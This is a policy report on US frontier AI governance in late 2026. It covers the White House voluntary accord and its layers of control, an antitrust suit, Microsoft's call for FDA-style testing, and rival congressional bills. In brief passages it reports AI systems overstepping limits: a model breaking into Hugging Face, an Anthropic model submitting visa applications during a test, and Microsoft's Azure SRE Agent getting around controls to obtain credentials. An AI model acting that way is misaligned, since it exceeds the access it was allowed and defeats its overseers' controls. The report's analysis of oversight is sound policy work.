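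An executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else, so actions are better evidence of what the companies meant. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. On September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Both decisions probably cost it money, though a company can have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

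### The antitrust problem

A company may slow its AI development on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its competitors to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn whatever the motive. Safety is a difficult defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

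Amodei therefore asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, pointed out that companies had nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe, so a US waiver would have solved only part of the problem.

On September 18 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They cite Amodei's remark that companies would need a waiver to coordinate their pace and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

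Those remarks could help either side. The subscribers can argue that Amodei knew an agreement would be illegal and that Altman accepted Amodei's invitation anyway. The companies can reply that people don't ask for permission to do what they have already agreed to do, and that Altman was describing what OpenAI would do alone. Courts generally require more than similar behaviour by competitors to prove an agreement, which favours the companies unless private messages show that they made a deal.

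A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would not have prevented the lawsuit, because customers can sue under the same law. Protecting companies from customers' suits would take an act of Congress. Regulators could also publish guidance on what cooperation they consider lawful. That might be enough for companies that want to share test results or warn one another about flaws. It would help less with limits on the speed of development, where the legal risk is greatest. Musk's peer review might also need such guidance, since companies that share unreleased models learn one another's plans.

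### The accord of September 29

On the morning of September 29, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. That afternoon he announced that technology executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

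The document has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
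2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Companies check their accounts in much the same way. The finance department keeps the books, internal and outside auditors examine them, and a committee of the board reads the results. But accountants follow detailed rules that somebody else wrote, while an AI auditor under the accord only has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company that intended to check one conversation in a million for signs of a biological attack could therefore pass if it did so.

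The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company never releases. Musk's pre-release reviews would have missed the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but the accord's first layer, as written, directly addresses that kind of incident.

It contains much less of what Amodei had requested 17 days earlier.

| Amodei's request | The accord |
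|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Common safety standards, set with government help | The companies "meet regularly" to set standards |
| Limits on the speed of AI progress | None |
| An antitrust waiver | None |
| Agreements with other countries | None |

The regular meetings are also the only part of the accord that resembles Musk's plan. The accord does not require companies to show one another their models or to warn the government about a competitor.

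Amodei told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he did not want to cooperate much because America was ahead.

#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of voluntary commitments. It sets no penalties, does not provide for government testing, and gives no official the power to block a model. It also does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds, so in that respect it is weaker than California's transparency law.

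Trump argued that the companies would behave because "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company could lose customers after a disaster, but OpenAI had the same reason to be careful before its models broke into Hugging Face, and it still missed the early signs.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps in any case (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). A law that codified only these steps would make audits compulsory but would not let the government test a model or stop its release.

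Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of what they had promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan viewed the accord more favourably, as a balance between innovation and regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

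### What has happened since

Trump said he was considering a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The accord therefore has official supervisors, but they answer to a president who has promised not to restrict AI.

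The task force soon had to deal with an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. It told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" but did not name a penalty. Companies still had reason to take the warning seriously because of the order against Fable 5 in June.

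On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days (until mid-February 2027) to settle how the government should handle AI. Michael was to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and Clayton was to help run a working group on the accord. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not discuss new laws or rules.

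The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the task force and agreed to these dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
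| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta or Nvidia has hired an auditor. But the six companies have only a month to find auditors, and hardly any qualified ones exist. Each company can also choose its own auditor. The auditors may start work before the minimum standards exist, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits.

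## Brad Smith: an agency with legal powers like the drug regulator's

On December 3, 2026, the six companies in the White House accord agreed on dates for hiring auditors. Microsoft had not signed the accord, and five days later its president, Brad Smith, said that voluntary rules were not enough. In a speech in Washington, he asked Congress to give an executive agency legal authority to impose safety standards on AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets and approves drugs, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

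Smith (2026) wrote in *AI safety can't wait*, a blog post published the same day, that technology was moving faster than people's ability to keep the public safe. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Smith wants a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027.

### The case against self-regulation

Smith called self-regulation "vital" but argued that it rarely keeps people's trust once a technology grows dangerous, AsiaOne reported. He blamed competition more than bad intentions, saying that the industry has built a system that "no one within it controls" (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). One careful company cannot fix this, because its competitors will carry on. Smith praised Anthropic's voluntary waiting period and OpenAI's support for new standards but called these steps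 insufficient, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*.

People may distrust a voluntary scheme even if it works well, and a law could reassure them without making any model safer. The argument from trust therefore mainly supports having someone other than the developer run the tests. To justify giving an agency power over releases, Smith also needs evidence that companies miss serious problems. The Hugging Face break-in is one example. Another involves Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an AI system that helps run cloud services. Microsoft's white paper describes how the agent got around controls to obtain and store credentials, according to an account in The Next Web that KBY Technologies cites.

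"The best time to act is before accidents happen," Smith said. American drug law, by contrast, developed after accidents. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, Congress first required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries, it required them to show that drugs worked. Acting early could avoid such harm, but legislators then have to guess which accidents will happen. Smith proposes creating the legal powers now and having the government decide how to use them based on evidence.

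### What the agency could do

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the white paper that accompanied the post, proposes compulsory government testing before the release of any model at the "true frontier". If an ability became too dangerous to leave to private decisions, the government could first demand more information, tests, safeguards and monitoring, or set conditions on how the developer released the model. If necessary, it could then restrict the developer's access to computing power or put the ability under stronger public control.

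In the blog post, Smith asks for "explicit legal authority" for the government to halt or delay the release of a model it considers too dangerous. This is weaker than the FDA's power in one important respect. A drug needs approval before it can be sold, so it stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas an AI developer with inconclusive test results could release its model unless the agency acted. Smith's speech suggests a stricter system, closer to the FDA's, than his post does, and Congress would have to choose between the two.

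It is also unclear which open-weight models would be exempt from testing. Constantin reports that Microsoft wants to exempt them so that smaller developers don't face rules they cannot meet. KBY Technologies describes the exemption as covering only open-weight models below the frontier. The difference matters because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so testing before release is more important for a frontier open-weight model than for a closed one.

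Testing before public release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. In its September letter to the Senate, ARI's coalition asked for tests before internal deployment too. Microsoft's proposed limits on autonomous AI research would partly fill this gap, tightening as the systems became more capable and worked with less supervision.

#### The proposed bans

Smith argues in his post that private companies should not be allowed to develop AI designed to break encryption, or to pursue recursive self-improvement with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. The white paper is more cautious and calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous abilities off limits.

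The encryption ban would be hard to write. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their cryptography findings while testing unreleased models. A ban on AI "designed" to break encryption might not apply to a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at it. A broader ban could stop companies from finding weaknesses in time to warn defenders.

By contrast, the ban on self-improvement would forbid almost nothing if read literally, because nobody has unlimited computing power. Congress would have to decide how much computing power and how little supervision are too dangerous.

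Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong "in a national lab rather than at a company" such as Microsoft. That would go well beyond the FDA model, since the FDA regulates drug companies but does not take over their laboratories.

#### Who would do the work

Smith urged the government to hire more experts in AI safety. He conceded that agencies can lack skilled staff, move slowly or fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. According to KBY Technologies, he proposes addressing these problems with more public investment, objective regulators and review by the courts.

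Courts are better at correcting a strict agency than a lenient one. A company whose model the agency blocks has a reason to sue, but people a model might hurt next year usually have no case yet. The white paper also proposes bringing in the industry's expertise "from the start", while leaving important decisions to the government. An agency that learned its work from AI companies might adopt their view of how much risk is acceptable.

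### What changed since 2023

Smith made a similar request in May 2023, nine days after Sam Altman asked the Senate for licences. "We would benefit from a new agency," he said in a speech in Washington, Treasury & Risk (2023) reported. He wanted the most powerful AI models to be licensed, a requirement that Fortune (2023) compared to the banking rules that prevent fraud and money laundering. Microsoft's plan also included licences for the data centres used to run those models.

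| | 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new agency | An executive agency, which Microsoft has not named |
| Most capable models | Licences | Compulsory government tests, and a power to halt or delay release |
| Data centres | Licences | Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power |
| Emergency controls | "Safety brakes" for high-risk systems | Safety brakes that someone outside the system controls |

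Smith still wants the government to make the final decision and compares AI to older regulated technologies. In September 2023 he likened safety brakes for AI to those in elevators, as GeekWire reported. The bans are new, and he has stopped asking for licences, although compulsory tests and a power to halt releases could have much the same effect.

His position was less consistent in between. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Smith supported the licensing scheme proposed by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. His written testimony for the May 2025 hearing asked for faster permits for energy projects and more government data for training AI, according to The Star's *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). At that hearing he agreed that approval requirements would slow innovation. In February 2026 he said that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing, as Hersey (2026)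 reported in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*. But he was talking about matters such as child safety and the future of work, which are not the main subject of his December plan.

Smith became more critical after the government's action against Fable 5. In July he complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026). He told Fortune (2026) that the government lacked the tools it needed, but warned against being "heavy-handed". By October he was saying that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk and calling for incident reports and an emergency brake, according to Revell's *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (2026).

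In December he nevertheless praised the administration for intervening "informally" to make AI companies delay releases or do more tests. He can think the delays were useful and still want a law defining when officials may demand them.

### Know your customer

Microsoft wants "know your customer" rules for AI and compares them to those that banks adopted after the September 11 attacks, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*. Banks must identify their customers, watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions.

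Cloud providers would check customers who rent enough computing power for frontier AI. Other companies would check people seeking special access to high-risk abilities, such as a model with fewer safeguards against hacking. In both cases the company would have to establish who ultimately controls the account, even when the customer buys through an intermediary, and keep checking for signs of evasion or serious misuse. Cloud providers would also flag suspicious activity.

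The United States restricts sales of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but they may still be able to rent computing power from American cloud providers. Suppose a firm in Singapore rents 20,000 chips in an American data centre on behalf of a Chinese AI developer. The chips never leave the United States, and a provider that checked only the name on the contract would see a customer from Singapore. Microsoft's plan would require the provider to look for the company behind the order.

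Finding the Chinese developer would not by itself make the deal illegal, and the government might have no clear power to stop it unless Congress passes the pending bill on remote access.

The developer could also divide its order among several providers so that each part looked too small to check, as money launderers divide large deposits. Someone would have to combine the providers' records to notice this. Or the developer could rent from a provider in a country without such rules, which is why Microsoft wants governments to agree on a common minimum. Even then, the rules would not affect chips that Chinese companies already own.

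Better customer checks might have limited the disruption in June, when Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. With such checks, Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 available to verified Americans among its small group of security partners. The checks would have helped much less with Fable, which hundreds of millions of people used.

#### Microsoft's own interests

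Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the main American cloud providers, so they would do much of this checking. Microsoft says it already checks some customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A law would therefore cost Microsoft less than it would cost a provider that has no checks in place, and would stop competitors from attracting customers with looser checks. Microsoft says larger providers should share their tools with smaller ones, which would reduce its cost advantage.

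Microsoft also develops AI models and gives them to CAISI for testing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants to build a superintelligence "aligned with human interests" and has promised to stop if it threatens to escape control, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025).

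The definition of the "true frontier" could therefore be worth a lot of money to Microsoft. A narrow definition might cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Microsoft's models. Its competitors would face compulsory tests while it continued to sell computing power. But Microsoft has also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it would lose money if tests delayed OpenAI's products. It would also lose business if the largest AI systems moved to a national laboratory. Commercial interest does not explain the whole plan, but it is a good reason for someone other than Microsoft to define the frontier.

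### Is an AI model like a drug?

A drug manufacturer first states what its product is for. To show that a new pill lowers blood pressure, it randomly assigns patients to take the pill or a placebo, then compares the two groups' blood pressure. The FDA then weighs the benefit against the side effects for that use and dose.

The same general-purpose model can write a wedding speech or look for flaws in a hospital's software. It has no dose, and no single measurement shows whether it is safe. Unlike a drug's side effects, the harm it causes can depend on an attacker's ingenuity. A developer can also change a model after testing, whereas a pill normally keeps the same ingredients after its trial.

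The best reply is that an agency does not have to judge every use of a model and could test only for a few catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons. The FDA also leaves many uses untested, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the agency never considered. Tests of AI can also measure outcomes, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did by counting how many novices finished the core tasks with and without AI models.

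The trial by Hong and colleagues also shows how hard it would be to copy the drug system. Only 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the sequence. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual level of statistical significance. That is about 640 people in total, more than four times the 153 in their trial. By the time such a trial finished, the developer might have replaced the model.

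Drug regulators partly solve the problem of time by sometimes accepting an early sign that a treatment works, such as less HIV in a patient's blood, rather than waiting to see whether patients live longer. Tests on a simulated computer network can provide a similar early sign for AI. The British network tests gave a clear result within days, though an undefended network is only a stand-in for a real company's.

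The comparison with drugs is therefore a better guide to who should have to provide evidence than to how much that evidence would prove. Requiring a developer to support its safety claims before release makes sense even if the tests are imperfect. But passing would mean only that the model showed no serious danger in the areas the agency examined, under the conditions it chose.

### The bills before Congress

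Members of Congress were already drafting such laws when Smith spoke. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do before release |
|---|---|---|
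| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Require government approval for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block a dangerous model |

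The MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval, because a model would stay off the market unless the regulator approved it. The revised FRONTIER Act would give the government the power Smith wants to halt releases, but not the binding standards he also wants. The SAFE AI draft would go further than he does in some ways. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, at the end of Smith's timetable, they would start around December 2028.

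The FRONTIER Act has become much stricter. In June Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan as a cosponsor. That version relied on risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, and was meant to prevent states from each having different rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December the revised version had added a power to block models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

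Congress is acting on AI bills much more slowly than they are being drafted. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

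Democrats won both houses in November, so they will decide which bills come to a vote. That improves the chances of a strict law passing Congress, but President Trump could veto it. KBY Technologies, relaying a report in the *Financial Times*, says that the administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even bipartisan bills. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the votes in both houses, so supporters would need many Republicans. Only one sponsor in the table, Maloy, is a Republican.

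### The letter from Trump's allies

Some of Trump's supporters want the approval requirement that his administration has resisted. In May 2026 more than 60 of them signed a letter asking him to require testing and government approval before companies deploy potentially dangerous frontier models, Axios reported. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, and the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former White House official, and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. The signatories compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear technology and aircraft, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

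Most people in the White House thought America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light. Even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval. Trump's order the following month asked for voluntary tests and ruled out using its provisions to require licences.

The letter makes it harder to dismiss compulsory approval as a Democratic idea, and could make supporting it somewhat less politically risky for Republican legislators. But the named signatories are activists and commentators, who cannot vote to override a veto. Their worries also differ from Smith's. Bannon had warned for more than a year about AI destroying jobs, which a model could do even if it passed every test for hacking and biological weapons.

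## Industry figures who oppose or doubt approval before release

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Yet in September 2026 he said that an unsafe AI product should stay in the laboratory, just as an unfinished aircraft engine should. Most prominent industry figures who resist government approval accept that somebody should test AI before people use it, but they object to letting officials decide whether a model has passed.

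### What the opponents accept and reject

Huang compared AI to aircraft engines at a meeting hosted by King Charles in Scotland. He argued that because AI underlies many products, lawmakers should regulate those products, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Regulate the products*. Healthcare and transport already have their own rules, and legislators could add to them when something goes wrong. He wanted companies to test products strictly in sealed laboratories, which he called "good old-fashioned engineering".

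Regulating products works well for medical scanners that use AI, which a drug and device regulator already examines. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which is both the technology and the product. Someone who uses a chatbot to break into a company's network is not working in a regulated industry, so no existing regulator would have tested the chatbot for that danger.

Huang also blamed AI's recent security problems on products that were not ready for release. That does not explain the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Huang's request for sealed laboratories, however, addresses that incident.

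His other statements are harder to reconcile. In June he told the Associated Press that some government regulation and safety standards were needed (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). Later in the summer he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. By September 18 he wanted the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He also said that it should do so whatever anyone else did, but would never ship a product before it was ready (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A company can research quickly and still test carefully before a sale, but it cannot always go as fast as possible and also slow down when it feels out of control.

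#### Zuckerberg's memo

In July, Axios heard that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was writing a memo on AI. He outlined his argument in the *Wall Street Journal* later that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The full memo, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared on August 10.

Zuckerberg thinks the main danger is that a few companies or governments will control the most powerful AI. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had such a system, defenders would use it to make their software secure.

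The lawyers are evenly matched because they argue in the same court, before a judge, but attackers and defenders often are not. An attacker needs one unpatched flaw, while software maintainers already have thousands of AI-discovered flaws to repair. The imbalance could be worse in biology, where an attacker might need to release a pathogen only once and defenders would have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological risk, asking for "additional humility" and controls on dangerous materials. He would change course if harmful examples emerged, but the first such example involving a contagious pathogen might be an epidemic.

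Instead of a review before release, he proposes that companies lend the government technical staff and give it training checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Officials could then find and fix weaknesses in critical systems while the company finished the model, so the public would not have to wait.

Sharing a checkpoint has an advantage over Demis Hassabis's plan, which would give reviewers up to 30 days with a model, because the government could receive the checkpoint much earlier, when the developer could still change the training. But the finished model may have abilities that the checkpoint lacked, and developers often add safeguards late. The memo also gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming.

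Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. He controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who withhold approval.

A week after publishing the memo, Zuckerberg raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator when President Trump phoned him. He did not ask Trump to drop the plan but argued that the people appointed should share Trump's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The plan he was trying to soften already relied on the industry to regulate itself. The two options left were a company-funded body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

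The table summarises his position and those of four other prominent opponents.

| Person | What he accepts | What he opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Strict testing by companies; laws on particular products; the White House accord | Rules for AI as a technology |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Early government access to models; board approval of releases; the White House accord | Reviews that delay American releases |
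| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | A standards body run by the industry | Licensing and direct government regulation |
| Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google Brain | Rules for particular uses of AI | Rules for the underlying models |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Rules for particular uses of AI | Rules that restrict research or open release |

The White House accord gives the government no say over releases, so Huang and Zuckerberg could sign it without giving up anything in the last column.

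### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

On a podcast in January 2026, Huang asked why industry leaders were urging governments to "create regulations to suffocate startups", according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. He thought no company should ask for more regulation and called the intentions of those who did "deeply conflicted", in a Business Insider report quoted on Slashdot. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In November 2025, LeCun told a US senator he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture.

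The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the laws shut down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who ask for regulation. That year Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, similarly called President Biden's executive order on AI a case of regulatory capture.

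Regulation can help large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If a set of rules cost any developer $20 million a year in lawyers, evaluators and security staff, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but less than 0.1% for one earning $30 billion. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have most of the staff they would need.

The $20 million figure is invented, but research on privacy law suggests the effect is real. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, this use had fallen by 15% for European visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the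 year, but it lasted in advertising.

However, the privacy law also applied to small companies, while most of the AI proposals exempt them. Anthropic's framework exempts developers below its revenue and spending thresholds, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Hassabis would test only the most capable models. A start-up that built an accounting tool on someone else's model would have no new duties under any of these plans. Huang's claim about suffocating start-ups does not match the proposals as written.

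The argument is stronger for the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Even they could probably bear the direct cost, which in the example above would add 2% to the spending of a developer with a $1 billion annual research budget. Delay could do more harm. If a review holds up a new model for a month, Google still has its advertising business, but a young company with one product has little else to sell. Reviewers could reduce this disadvantage by completing every review within the same short deadline and not letting large companies jump the queue.

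There is also evidence against the idea that the leading companies want strict rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Google and Meta raised objections to it, although all three could have afforded to comply. According to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a campaign group that has opposed the congressional candidate Alex Bores. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act. Andreessen's firm is also a major donor to the group, even though Andreessen called AI executives bootleggers.

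Some critics accuse OpenAI of wanting too little regulation. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the broad policy ideas the company published in April 2026 provided "cover for regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, liked some of those ideas but hoped OpenAI would stop attacking politicians who promoted the same policies.

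Large companies can also capture regulation by getting weak rules. A mild federal law that replaced stricter state laws would place little burden on the leading companies and protect them from tougher rules. The evidence about OpenAI supports this charge better than it supports Huang's, because OpenAI's June blueprint would override state safety laws without giving the federal testers a veto. The risk of weak rules is a reason to strengthen them or leave state laws in place, the opposite of what Huang and Sacks want.

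### Would a delay hand the lead to China?

Zuckerberg makes the most direct case about China. He writes in his memo that competitors copy AI innovations within months and customers always want the best model, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He argues that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put America's lead at risk.

The lead is small by most measures. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone could download on December 3, 2026, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private, so the real gap between the two countries could be smaller.

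If America were three months ahead and the government reviewed every new American model for 30 days, customers would get each model a month later and the public lead would fall to two months. Later reviews would not shrink the lead further, because a developer could train its next model while officials tested the current one. Zuckerberg calls a two-month lead incredibly valuable.

This offers no reassurance if the review has no deadline. If an agency held a model for six months, it would erase the whole public lead, and companies might invest less in models they could not be sure of selling. The competition argument is therefore strong against an open-ended veto but fairly weak against a short test. Zuckerberg accepts that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks might be safer.

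Delaying a model's public release also need not deprive the American government of it. Officials would have the model during the test, and the developer could use it for its own research. The delay would mainly hurt customers and the company's sales.

Approval before release might even slow some Chinese developers. *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (Axios, 2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi by distilling Anthropic's technology. If Chinese companies learn from American models this way, they cannot start until those models are available. Zuckerberg does not want to restrict distillation. He writes that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe", which would also help Chinese companies catch up.

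Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. These checks deal largely with political content, and passing them does not show that a model is safe from misuse by hackers. But they make it harder to argue that any check before release means losing to China.

#### Disagreement over chips

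The opponents also disagree with each other about chip exports to China, which may matter more than a month's review. Zuckerberg says that limits on selling advanced chips to China have slowed foreign developers, and he wants to keep the limits. Huang has long argued for selling more chips there, partly to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Axios notes that his good relations with the Trump administration have coincided with permission to resume some of those exports.

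Huang may be right that a complete ban would encourage China to build better chips. But more computing power could help a Chinese developer all year, while a 30-day test delays an American release once. Someone who thinks even a month's delay is too dangerous should worry at least as much about chip exports.

### What approval would do to open-weight models

On July 24, 2026, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open-weight models, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. About 25 companies signed the letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

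The letter's signatories argue that open models give start-ups and universities access to AI they could not afford to build, stop a few companies from controlling the technology, and improve security because many researchers can look for flaws. They compare open models to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet, and warn against "premature restrictions".

The claims about access and competition are persuasive. A university can adapt an open-weight model to its own research without asking the developer, and the developer can't later raise the price or withdraw the model. The security claim is only partly convincing. A programmer can read open-source code, find a mistake and send out a correction, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights like that, and a correction doesn't change the copies that criminals have already downloaded. Still, outsiders can study and test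 an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. Zuckerberg also points out that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities while responding to its security incident.

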